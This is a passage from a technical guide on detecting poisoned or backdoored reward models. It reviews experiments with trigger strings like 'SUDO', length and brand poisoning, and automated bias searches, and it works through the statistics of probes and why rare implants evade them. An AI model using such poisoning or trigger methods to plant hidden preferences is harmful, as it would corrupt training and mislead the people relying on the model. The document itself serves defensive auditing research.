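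A preference can also fail to appear in the outputs under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a DPO experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favoured a negative stance towards AI. The trained models preferred the poisoned response in nearly all of these pairs, but their answers to new prompts showed the stance much less consistently. This comparison is weakened by the models having already seen the training pairs. Testing them on matched pairs for new prompts would show whether the preference had failed to generalise, or whether the models had the preference but seldom wrote such answers.

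### Trigger phrases

The experiments with triggers are closer to a proper probe, because adding a fixed string leaves the rest of the text alone. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, put the trigger "SUDO" at the end of the prompt. Their poisoned reward models were supposed to prefer harmless responses as usual, but harmful ones whenever the trigger was present. They tested this on about 2,200 pairs with and without the trigger. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the harmless response scored higher. The two reward models had 7 and 13 billion parameters:

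| Share of poisoned pairs | 7B, without trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, without trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

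Reward models trained on unpoisoned data were barely sensitive to the trigger, which changed their accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. When 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) was poisoned, the trigger lowered accuracy by about 30 points. When 5% or more was poisoned, the models preferred the harmful response with the trigger about as often as they preferred the harmless one without it.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the relevant measure is the interaction from the four-score design. Rando and Tramèr plotted the harmless response's lead with the trigger against its lead without it. The two had a strong positive correlation in the clean models. As the share of poisoned data increased, the correlation became negative, and the pairs that the model ranked most confidently without the trigger were among those that the trigger reversed. An auditor should therefore keep the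 harmless and harmful responses in the same order when calculating every interaction. If a trigger turns a lead of 3 into a lead of −3, the interaction is −6 with the harmless response first and +6 with the harmful one first. If the order were random, the interactions would average about zero, even on a thoroughly poisoned model.

Six other strings worked similarly, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, so the trigger did not have to look suspicious. A reward model poisoned only with conversations about one harmful topic, such as murder, also reacted to the trigger across the whole test set. With 1% poisoned data, its accuracy fell to 36.3%, so a probe with mixed prompts would have detected the poisoning. However, the experiments tested each reward model with its own trigger and did not use an unrelated string as a control, so they do not show whether such a string would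 have caused the same reversal.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the same kind of trigger and reports that a single meaningless word can systematically reverse a poisoned reward model's rankings. One of its examples has nothing to do with harm. Without the trigger, the reward model preferred the correct answer, that California produces the most peaches of any US state. With the trigger, it preferred the answer that Georgia does. If this example is typical, the trigger makes the model prefer worse answers in general, and an auditor could find the trigger without knowing what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted.

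However, a reversal does not prove that someone implanted a trigger. In another example, the same researchers gave the better answer a warning that a response might be misleading, and gave the worse one a sentence calling the response safe and helpful. This also reversed the ranking, without any poisoned data.

A trigger can also be part of the response. The experiments in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* used the word "GOOD!" and the sentence "That is a good question!", each placed before the response, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The test added the trigger to the response that people liked less and measured how often it won. Averaged over four datasets, the results were:

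| Reward model | Worse response wins, clean model without trigger | With the word | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1B | 29.8% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaMA, 7B | 24.7% | 85.5% | 88.4% |

The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary pairs was at most about 2 points lower than the clean models'. The trigger had to overcome a real difference in quality, so it would probably have won even more often between two otherwise identical responses.

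These results lack a comparison with a clean reward model tested on the same triggers. Both triggers are friendly remarks, which an untampered model might reward too. In the prefix experiment on legal advice, adding "I am a woman" to the worse response lowered an untampered model's accuracy by 18 points. The triggers here raised the worse response's win rate by 56 to 64 points, so a model's natural sensitivity to such remarks is unlikely to explain most of the effect, but a few hundred comparisons on the clean model would have settled whether it does.

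More recent work such as *GREAT* (2025) uses triggers defined by the emotional content of a prompt. To test for these, an auditor has to rewrite prompts instead of inserting a string.

### Length

*RLHFPoison* reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a policy write longer answers. The average answer grew from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens, and the poisoned policy gave the longer answer for 73.1% of the prompts.

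The effect on the reward model was less obvious. On pairs from the test data, the clean reward model scored the longer response higher 41.5% of the time and the poisoned one 50.2%, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. An auditor who expected 50% from an untampered model would have cleared the poisoned model and suspected the clean one, so the tampering is visible only when the two are compared.

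The pairs contained different responses, so safety and content varied along with length. A matched length probe would have compared each answer with a padded version of itself. To match the policy's change, the padding would need to add about 23 tokens to a 63-token answer, or roughly a third. Making answers three or four times as long would test a much larger change. The experiment did not measure the effect of padding, which could have been stronger or weaker than 8.7 points.

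When the preference depended on the word "How" in the question, it was easier to see:

| Share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with "How" | 32.9% | 64.8% |
| Other prompts | 43.6% | 44.3% |

In the poisoned model, the longer response won 20.5 percentage points more often on "How" questions than on other prompts. In the clean model it won 10.7 points less often, so the poisoning had an effect of about 31 points. The clean model is a necessary baseline because the two groups contain different questions, and the dataset evidently contained a preference for shorter answers to "How" questions even without poisoning.

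On the other prompts, the reward model's preference for length hardly changed, yet the policy's answers grew from 62.3 to 71.1 tokens. The policy had probably learned to write longer answers to "How" questions and then did the same elsewhere. Conclusions drawn from the reward model alone can therefore be wrong. A probe that left out "How" questions would have found almost nothing, although the policy changed on all kinds of prompts.

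A probe can also show whether cleaning the data has worked. One simple defence in *RLHFPoison* removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, in the hope that most of the poisoned ones would be among them. The longer response's win rate fell only from 50.2% to 49.5%, still 8 points above the clean model's. The new policy's answers averaged 76.8 tokens, shorter than before the clean-up but nearly 14 tokens longer than the clean policy's.

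## How can candidate features be found when none is suspected?

Every probe so far started from a named feature, such as Coca-Cola, "velmora quint" or extra length. An auditor without a suspicion first needs a list of features to test. Wang and colleagues had language models write and refine such a list, using only the scores from the reward model. The researchers were looking for natural biases, so an auditor looking for tampering would have to change parts of the method.

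### Proposing, testing and varying features

The search covers one topic at a time, because a preference may exist only for some kinds of prompts. Wang and colleagues described 20 topics, such as requests to draft a workplace email, and language models turned each description into a set of prompts. For each topic, the search has five steps:

1. *Propose.* Six open language models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and lists features that seem to go with a high score. After merging similar suggestions, the search starts with up to 64 candidates.
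2. *Make pairs.* GPT-5-mini rewrites sampled answers so that they have the feature, changing as little else as possible. The original answers serve as the versions without it.
3. *Measure.* The reward model gives a mean reward difference for each candidate. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs, which gives a second win rate. A candidate is promising if the reward model prefers the feature and the judge doesn't.
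4. *Vary.* The search keeps the 16 most promising candidates. A language model writes four variations of each, and these go through the same test on another batch of prompts. After five rounds of testing and about 320 candidates, ten remain.
5. *Validate.* The survivors face held-out prompts and three rewriting models from different companies.

Wang and colleagues inverted the scores they showed the proposing model, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst. The proposing model then looked for faults in those answers, and the reward model may have rewarded any of the faults it found. They also didn't tell the proposing model that it was searching for biases in a reward model, since it might then have listed biases described in its training data.

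To pass validation, a candidate needed a positive reward difference and a judge win rate below 50%, both still significant after correcting for the number of candidates. Zero to five candidates per topic usually passed. Wang and colleagues then manually removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

### What the search found in Skywork's reward model

They ran the search on the Llama-based Skywork reward model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a further set of unseen prompts, where an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, ten candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Three more were significant only for the reward model, two only for the judge, and two for neither. Here are six of the 17, with the reward difference for each rewriter:

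| Topic | Feature | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 17–26% |
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 8–18% |
| The model's own consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 11–12% |
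| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 2% |
| Python questions | Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 50% |
| Ideas for TikTok videos | Long paragraphs instead of short bullet points | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 18–33% |

The last row shows why a search needs more than one rewriter. With GPT-5-mini, long paragraphs appeared to raise the score by 6.37 points, but with Claude Haiku the difference was close to zero, and the feature failed the final test. GPT-5-mini also produced the largest of the three differences for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with the third expected by chance. It was the only rewriter used during the search, so the search probably favoured features for which GPT-5-mini's side effects happened to raise the score. Alternatively, GPT-5-mini may write these features into the text more strongly than the other rewriters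 do.

The checks on pair quality would not have revealed this. GPT-5-mini, which also served as the grader, gave the top mark of 10 to 86% of its own rewrites, 86% of Grok's and 78% of Claude Haiku's. In the guessing test, 93% of the guesses were essentially right. Yet the reward differences from two rewriters editing the same answers had a correlation of only about 0.5. Part of the disagreement is harmless, because two faithful edits can differ in wording or position. But a high mark doesn't mean another rewriter would give the same result.

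The "Hope this helps!" row is the most instructive for an auditor. All three rewriters show that the reward model favors the phrase, but the judge scores it neutrally, so the search doesn't count it as a bias. The search could miss an implanted brand preference for the same reason, since a judge is unlikely to penalize "cold Coca-Cola" in an answer about picnics. A reference model would be a better comparison than a judge, because the search would then keep the features that only the suspect model rewards. Wang and colleagues note that their setup works for any two models with different preferences. Replacing the judge would also save money, because calls to Claude were their main cost.

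The search keeps only features that raise the score. Someone who wanted to harm a company could train a reward model to penalise every mention of it, and to catch this the auditor would also have to look for large negative differences.

### From a typo to triple spaces

None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so the proposing model can't have seen them. One answer did contain a typo, and the search reached triple spaces by varying that observation:

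| Round | Candidate | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two candidates lowered the reward, so a stricter search would have dropped them and never found the preference for spaces. They probably survived because the selection favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both reward difference and judge win rate. A lower win rate counts as better here, so a candidate with a win rate of 0% can't be beaten on both.

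In a later test on all 20 topics, triple spaces clearly raised the score on 11 and lowered it on 7. The mean difference ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails.

To see whether varying the candidates helps, Wang and colleagues compared searches with one, three and five rounds, each testing 320 candidates in total. Five rounds did best and one did worst. They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any survivors, so the advantage is plausible but not well established.

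### Testing a broader version of a finding

A discovered feature can be a narrow case of a more general one. After the search found the preference for unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand: specific, invented details about an event that never happened, but not obviously false. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that a person would prefer the version with the invented details.

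An auditor could generalise in the same way. If the search turned up a preference for one brand of soft drink, the next tests should cover the company's other products, its competitors and praise of the company.

### Preferences injected on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a reward model's natural biases, so they can't be used to measure how much a search misses. Wang and colleagues therefore added artificial preferences for three features that a program can recognise: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They added a constant to the reward model's score whenever an answer had the feature, without poisoning any training data. To replace the judge, they used the same reward model but subtracted the constant instead. With a constant of 1, an answer with headings that normally scores 2 would get 3 from the biased reward model and 1 from the replacement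 judge. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

The experiment tested only the proposing step, and Wang and colleagues report success rates under different conditions, not a total of preferences found and missed. For the "Sure" opening, the proposing model often named the feature even when the noise was much larger than the constant. The share of sampled answers with the feature mattered more. The model did best when many answers had the feature and many lacked it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it, because it then had little to compare. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, so 5 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

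Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that their search probably missed no obvious, widespread bias. The evidence is weaker for implanted preferences. Openings, headings and lists are among the first things a language model would mention when describing a set of answers, with or without scores, which may be why the noise made so little difference. A constant bonus is also simpler than a preference learned from poisoned data, which may be strong on some prompts and absent on others. A closer test would be to run the whole search on one of the reward models that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned and check whether it comes up with Pfizer or Coca Cola.

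### Contrastive explanations

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) look for edits that would reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses. They use a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness, neutrality and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both responses, then edits around those words to make the higher-scored response worse or the lower-scored one better. The reward model compares each edited response with the other, unedited one.

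In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the better response vague lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the other response. Making it encourage cheating reverses the ranking. Jiang and colleagues call an edit that reverses the ranking a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual, so they use "counterfactual" more narrowly than "counterfactual pair" does. Counting the reversals over many comparisons shows which attributes the reward model is most sensitive to.

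Whether an edit reverses the ranking depends partly on how much higher the preferred response scored before the edit, so an auditor should also record the change in score. Many of the edits deliberately change the quality of the response, and a reward model is working properly if it reacts strongly to a loss of correctness.

The larger problem for an auditor is that the list of attributes is fixed. An auditor can use it to find that a reward model's scores depend on neutrality, and an implanted preference for praise of a company might affect that result, but no attribute on the list would identify the company. Jiang and colleagues recommend adapting the list to the data, but to do that the auditor would again have to decide what to suspect.

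### RewardExplainer

He and colleagues also begin with two ranked responses, but they have a language model describe in its own words what the reward model may have preferred. A proposed behaviour passes if adding it to the lower-scored response raises that response's score and removing it from the higher-scored response lowers that response's score, as in their examples about waves and the MacBook's legs.

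What sets RewardExplainer apart is that it learns from these tests. A small language model first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then makes several proposals for each pair of responses, and DPO trains it to favour proposals that passed in both directions over those that didn't. After this training, it can propose features for a new pair without any rewriting. The table shows the share of proposals that passed in both directions, on 300 new pairs per reward model:

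| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, imitation only | RewardExplainer, trained on test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The training helped with all three reward models. The evaluation used a different rewriting model from the training, so the gain is unlikely to come entirely from the quirks of one rewriter. Still, more than half of the proposals failed in at least one direction, so an auditor should treat the proposals as candidates for a proper probe.

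A proposal that explains one pair may also fail to describe the reward model in general. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues derived six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, covering more than the question asked, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. But their summary of the model's overall preferences says it favors plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, which is hard to reconcile with a bias toward padding. Each may hold for different prompts, or one may be wrong. Testing both on a few hundred new prompts would help to decide between these explanations.

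As evidence that the six features matter, He and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of them. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having found the right features.

### Why rare names and strings are easily missed

These methods found only general writing habits, partly because the reward models were ordinary ones and partly because the methods make it hard to find anything else. RewardExplainer keeps a proposal only if the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or weaker in the lower-scored one, so a name that appears in neither response can't pass. Jiang and colleagues require their edited responses to be well-formed and meaningful, which rules out nonsense strings.

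Suppose an implanted preference rewards mentions of a small company that appears in one of every 1,000 sampled answers. If the proposing model reads 500 answers, there is a 39% chance that at least one names the company. Even then, the name is only one of many differences between that answer and the others. The phrase "velmora quint" would not appear in any of the sampled answers.

Varying the candidates can sometimes lead a search to the implanted feature. A search might move from "recommends specific products" to "names a soft drink" and then to "names Coca-Cola", provided that each step raises the score enough for the new candidate to be kept. This is more likely to work if reward models also favour related features, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found that many of their poisoned reward models also favoured replies that named a similar company. A search could not reach "velmora quint"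 in this way, because the candidate "contains an invented word" would make the rewriter invent other words, which the reward model was not trained to reward.

Testing names from a prepared list takes less work than a sophisticated search. A program can insert 1,000 names of companies, politicians and products into suitable sentences, using 50 responses for each name. This takes 50,000 scores and no rewriting by a language model, though with so many names, some will stand out by chance. The same approach soon becomes impossible for strings as they get longer. If the reward model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an auditor can try each token on its own, but there are 10 billion sequences of two tokens, and an invented phrase may well be longer.

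The search can also use answers from a policy already trained against the suspect reward model. Such a policy may have learned to produce the rewarded feature often, as Hahm and colleagues' policy did with the word "AI", which makes the feature much easier for the proposing model to detect. This doesn't help find a phrase that the policy never wrote in training. It also doesn't help find a trigger in the prompt, because the search only compares answers to the same prompt.

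The reward model's own scores can also guide the search. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model as its own adversary to find texts it misjudges, without a handwritten list of attributes. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods find individual texts, which are hard to turn into a description of a general preference. If the implanted feature is a trigger phrase, one text could be enough to identify it. The auditor could delete the text piece by piece, see which deletion lowers the score, and test the deleted words as the suspected feature in new pairs.

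## When is a reward difference evidence of tampering?

Suppose that, in a probe, responses naming Coca-Cola score 0.2 points higher on average than the same responses without the name. Someone may have implanted that preference, but an untampered reward model can produce the same difference in three ways.

A reward difference can arise without tampering. It may be due to chance, since reward differences vary from pair to pair and the sample may happen to contain prompts where the name raises the reward. In that case, the difference shrinks towards zero on fresh prompts. The rewriter may also have changed something other than the intended feature. For example, long paragraphs in TikTok answers seemed to earn far more points with one rewriter than with another. Fresh prompts don't reveal these off-target changes, because the rewriter makes them again, but a second rewriter or a mechanical edit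 may. Finally, the reward model may have a real but natural preference, like the one for structured answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, with an 89.5% win rate. A natural preference remains even with fresh prompts and perfect edits, so the auditor has to compare the feature with placebos, or the suspect model with a reference model.

Collecting more pairs helps only against chance.

### How many pairs does a probe need?

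The standard check for chance is a paired test, which divides the mean reward difference by its standard error:

z = mean difference / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of their reward differences. If the true mean is zero, z exceeds 1.645 in 5% of samples. This one-sided test can detect only an implanted liking. An auditor who also suspects an implanted dislike should flag z values above 1.96 or below -1.96. The pairs must be independent, so if one prompt supplies ten pairs, the auditor should average their differences and treat the average as one observation.

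Before collecting any pairs, the auditor can choose the smallest difference d worth detecting and calculate how many are needed:

n = ((z_alpha + z_power) × s / d)²

The cut-off, z_alpha, is 1.645, and a z_power of 1.282 corresponds to a 90% chance of exceeding it when the true difference is d. With d = 0.2 and s = 1, the test needs ((1.645 + 1.282) × 5)², or about 214 pairs. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many.

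The formula also shows that averaging over prompts where a preference isn't active increases the number of pairs needed. In the earlier example, a 2.0-point bonus applies to 5% of prompts and raises the mean by only 0.1, so detecting it in the overall mean takes about 1,020 pairs. If the affected prompts form one topic out of 20, testing each topic separately takes ten pairs per topic, or 200 in total, even after allowing for the 20 tests.

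Testing many candidates makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance. If an auditor tests 1,000 harmless features on 214 pairs each, the largest mean difference will be about 0.22 on average. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate by the number of candidates. This raises the cut-off for z from 1.645 to 3.89, and a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 then requires about 669 pairs per candidate.

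### Why zero is the wrong baseline

With 669 pairs, a mean difference of 0.2 gives z = 5.2. Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a million tests, so the auditor can be confident that the true difference isn't zero. But most features have a nonzero difference, whether or not anyone has implanted a preference for them. On 100 pairs, the 89.5% win rate for structure is 7.9 standard errors above 50%, and even the 60.1% for length is 2.0 above.

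A better question is whether the reward model reacts to Coca-Cola more strongly than to comparable names. The auditor puts several dozen placebo companies through the same edits and uses their results as the baseline:

z = (mean difference − placebo mean) / √(t² + s²/n)

The new quantity, t, is the standard deviation of the true effects across placebos. Suppose the placebo mean is 0 and t is 0.3, so the model naturally scores some companies 0.3 points higher and others 0.3 points lower. The denominator is then √(0.09 + 0.0015) = 0.302, and the same difference of 0.2 gives z = 0.7. About a quarter of placebo companies would have a z at least as high.

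Even with a million pairs, z would stay at 0.7, because n affects only the second term under the square root. Tests against zero, however, become more misleading as the sample grows. If 1,000 harmless companies have natural effects with a spread of 0.3, a test against zero on 669 pairs flags about 310 of them despite the Bonferroni correction, and with unlimited data it would flag half.

The better baseline also makes the test miss weak implants. To have a 90% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level, an implanted preference now has to add about 0.89 points to the natural effect, or 1.56 points if the test corrects for 1,000 candidates.

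The observed spread of the placebo results is slightly larger than t because it includes sampling noise. If placebos tested on 25 pairs each have an observed spread of 0.36, the noise adds s²/n = 0.04 to the variance, and t is √(0.36² − 0.04), or about 0.30. The formula also treats t as known, but five or six placebos give only a rough estimate of it, so the cut-off should then be higher.

An auditor who doesn't want to assume a bell-shaped distribution can rank the suspected feature among the placebos. If Coca-Cola were a harmless name, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 placebos. Reaching the 1 in 20,000 level required for 1,000 candidates would take 19,999 placebos. In practice, very small false-positive rates therefore depend on an assumption about how often harmless features have extreme effects, and a few dozen placebos can't test that assumption.

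Both methods assume that Coca-Cola would be an ordinary member of the placebo group if nobody had tampered with the model. The placebos must also be free of the implanted preference. In the experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the preference often spread to similar companies. Including some placebos from unrelated industries makes this spread visible.

### What does subtracting a reference model add?

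An auditor can use a reference model to remove any natural advantage that Coca-Cola has over the placebos. The auditor puts both models' rewards on a common scale, then subtracts the reference model's reward difference from the suspect model's for each pair.

How much this helps depends on how similarly the two models react to harmless features. Let ρ be the correlation between their true effects across the placebos. If both have a spread of t, the spread after subtraction is t × √(2(1 − ρ)). With t = 0.3 and 669 pairs, this gives:

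| Correlation ρ | Spread after subtraction | Smallest implant detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The last column uses the 5% level and assumes that s is still 1 after subtraction. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest implant the probe can detect is less than half the size it would be without the reference. At 0.5 there is no gain, and below 0.5, subtraction makes the probe less sensitive because it adds the reference model's own quirks. Subtracting only a fraction of the reference's difference, with the fraction fitted on the placebos, avoids most of this loss.

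The earlier difference of 0.2 gave z = 0.7 against placebos. If a reference with ρ = 0.9 also favours Coca-Cola by 0.2, subtracting the reference's difference leaves zero. If the reference disfavours Coca-Cola by 0.2, the remaining difference is 0.4 and z is 2.9. This exceeds the cut-off for a single suspected feature, but not the cut-off of 3.89 for 1,000 candidates.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and some pairs of models won't come close, such as those in Fein and colleagues' tests that reacted to longer answers in opposite ways. Differences in training can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of suspect language models with those of clean ones, which isn't a paired probe but also requires a reference. When the clean models under test had a different training recipe from the reference models, the detector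 flagged 2 of 6. It flagged none after each model's weight changes were rescaled to a typical size, but six models are too few to show how well the rescaling works in general.

### Setting a cut-off from the entity win rates

Published win rates for praise and criticism of six entities let us test these ideas on real reward models. A cut-off of 50% would flag the clean SHP model for both sentiments, because it already preferred the target replies to the original better ones. The same cut-off can also miss poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned a smaller reward model on HH-RLHF to favour criticism, and its win rate averaged 53.8% across the entities, with a standard deviation of 15.0. The cut-off would therefore probably miss two or three of the six, even though the larger clean model averaged only 13.9%.

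The alternative is to calculate the cut-off from the clean results. If win rates for harmless entities follow a bell curve, a seventh entity has a 5% chance of lying more than 2.18 standard deviations above the mean of the first six. (The usual 1.645 would be too low, because six values give only a rough idea of the mean and spread.) For a 1% chance, the figure is 3.63. Applied to the main experiments, this gives:

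| Dataset and preferred sentiment | Clean mean (standard deviation) | 5% cut-off | 1% cut-off | Poisoned models above 5% cut-off | Poisoned models above 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5% (8.2) | 48.3% | 60.3% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9% (1.8) | 17.8% | 20.4% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SHP, praise | 62.1% (7.9) | 79.3% | 90.8% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| SHP, criticism | 67.4% (5.2) | 78.7% | 86.3% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

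At the 5% level, the cut-offs are above the average clean result and detect all 24 poisoned models. At the 1% level, they miss three of the SHP models. The level cannot be set much lower. A search through 1,000 candidates requires a level of 1 in 20,000, at which the cut-off for praise on SHP would be a win rate of 157%, and a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

The 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each dataset has only one clean model, so the standard deviations measure how that model's win rate varies between entities, not how clean models differ. If none of six harmless entities exceeds a cut-off, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 harmless cases without a false alarm, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

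Subtracting the clean model's win rate would remove the large gap between the two datasets. But judging how unusual the remaining increases are requires knowing how far two clean models typically differ on the same replies, and the experiment included only one clean model.

Weaker poisoning is harder to detect. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used about half as many poisoned pairs on SHP, the average win rate for criticism fell from 88.5% to 72.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.5. That is below the 5% cut-off of 78.7%, so the probe would probably miss about four of the six models. Better-matched texts would solve this problem. When the same models scored criticism against praise of the same entity, criticism won in 86.3% of pairs on average. The clean model's rate was 52.2%, which puts the 5% cut-off at 63.5%, and all six models would probably exceed that.

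### One implant among 1,000 candidates

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 features, one of them implanted, with a 5% false positive rate and 90% power. The test flags about 50 of the 999 harmless features and has a 90% chance of flagging the implanted one, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. This happens because implanted features are so rare in the set. A flag multiplies the odds that a feature is implanted by 18, but that only raises them from 1 to 999 to 18 to 999, so a flagged feature is still probably harmless.

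The 5% also applies to each feature, not to each reward model. With 1,000 candidate features, practically every clean model would have at least one flagged, so "the probe found a suspicious preference" would be true of clean models too.

There are several ways to reduce the false flags, and each misses more real implants unless the auditor collects more pairs. The table assumes 214 pairs per candidate, an implanted difference of 0.2, and a baseline that has already removed natural preferences:

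| Rule | Expected false flags | Chance of catching the implant | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 50 | 90% | 2% |
| 5% level with at least two of three rewriters | 7 | 53% | 7% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 17% | 77% |

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but at this sample size it misses the implant five times out of six. Raising the number of pairs to 669 restores the 90% detection rate, and about 95% of flags are then correct. If only one in ten audited reward models contains an implant, only about 64% of flags are correct.

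Testing in two stages saves most of the additional scoring. The auditor screens all 1,000 candidates at the 5% level with 214 pairs each, then retests the roughly 51 that pass, using about 480 fresh pairs each and correcting for 51 tests. This takes about 238,000 pairs instead of 669,000. The implant has to pass both stages, so the chance of catching it falls to 81%. The retest must use new prompts because features that pass the screening tend to have reward differences that were inflated by chance on the old ones.

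False-discovery control is less strict because it limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, rather than the chance of having any. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the candidates from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability that a harmless feature would do at least as well by chance. For a limit of 5% and 1,000 candidates, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.00005, the next with 0.0001, and so on. The auditor then flags the last candidate whose p-value is within its threshold, along with every candidate before it.

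If an implant affects only one candidate, the procedure is hardly more powerful than Bonferroni, because there are no other real effects to loosen the limits. It does better when an implant affects many candidates, such as several Coca-Cola products, the company's name and praise of its taste. If an implant had an effect of 0.2 points on each of 20 of the 1,000 candidates, the chance of detecting any particular one would be about 32% instead of 17%. The auditor would probably detect several, which is enough to reveal the pattern.

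Requiring agreement across rewriters protects against a rewriter whose side effects raise the score, but it makes the implant harder to detect. In the table, splitting 214 pairs among three rewriters and requiring two to agree catches the implant 53% of the time, whereas a stricter test on all the pairs together, with the same number of false flags, would catch it 68% of the time. Agreement also doesn't protect against side effects that all three rewriters share, and language models may well share a habit such as correcting typos.

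Wang and colleagues combined this requirement with a Bonferroni correction. For each feature, they took the second-smallest of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by the 17 features under test, and required a result below 0.01. Suppose the p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.2. Then 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068, so the feature passes even though one rewriter provides almost no evidence of an effect. They say their earlier validation step, which also used a Bonferroni correction, may be overly conservative, and that they cared more about eliminating false positives. This makes sense for researchers who want to publish a list of real biases, but an auditor who fears missing an implant may prefer a looser rule.

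None of these corrections removes natural preferences, so they can't replace the placebo baseline.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the auditor can search the training data for Coca-Cola and read the matching preference pairs in an hour, checking 50 false flags takes about a week and a half. If missing an implant would be 100 times as bad as spending an hour on a check, then checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an implant exceeds 1%. Just under 2% of the uncorrected test's flags are correct, so even those flags are worth checking. An auditor who sees only scores and intends to accuse a supplier of tampering needs far stronger evidence.

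The auditor can use a low threshold for deciding what to inspect and a high one for making a claim. The auditor should fix both thresholds, the prompts, the placebos and the reference before scoring the suspect model. Otherwise, the auditor could easily find a combination afterwards that makes a favourite candidate stand out. For the same reason, a brand that became suspicious because of its score needs to be tested on fresh prompts, while one named in a tip-off can go straight to a single test at the 5% level.

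### Has anyone measured the false-positive rate?

A literature search found no study that runs a paired probe on a population of clean and poisoned reward models and counts the errors. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. These models are small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them.

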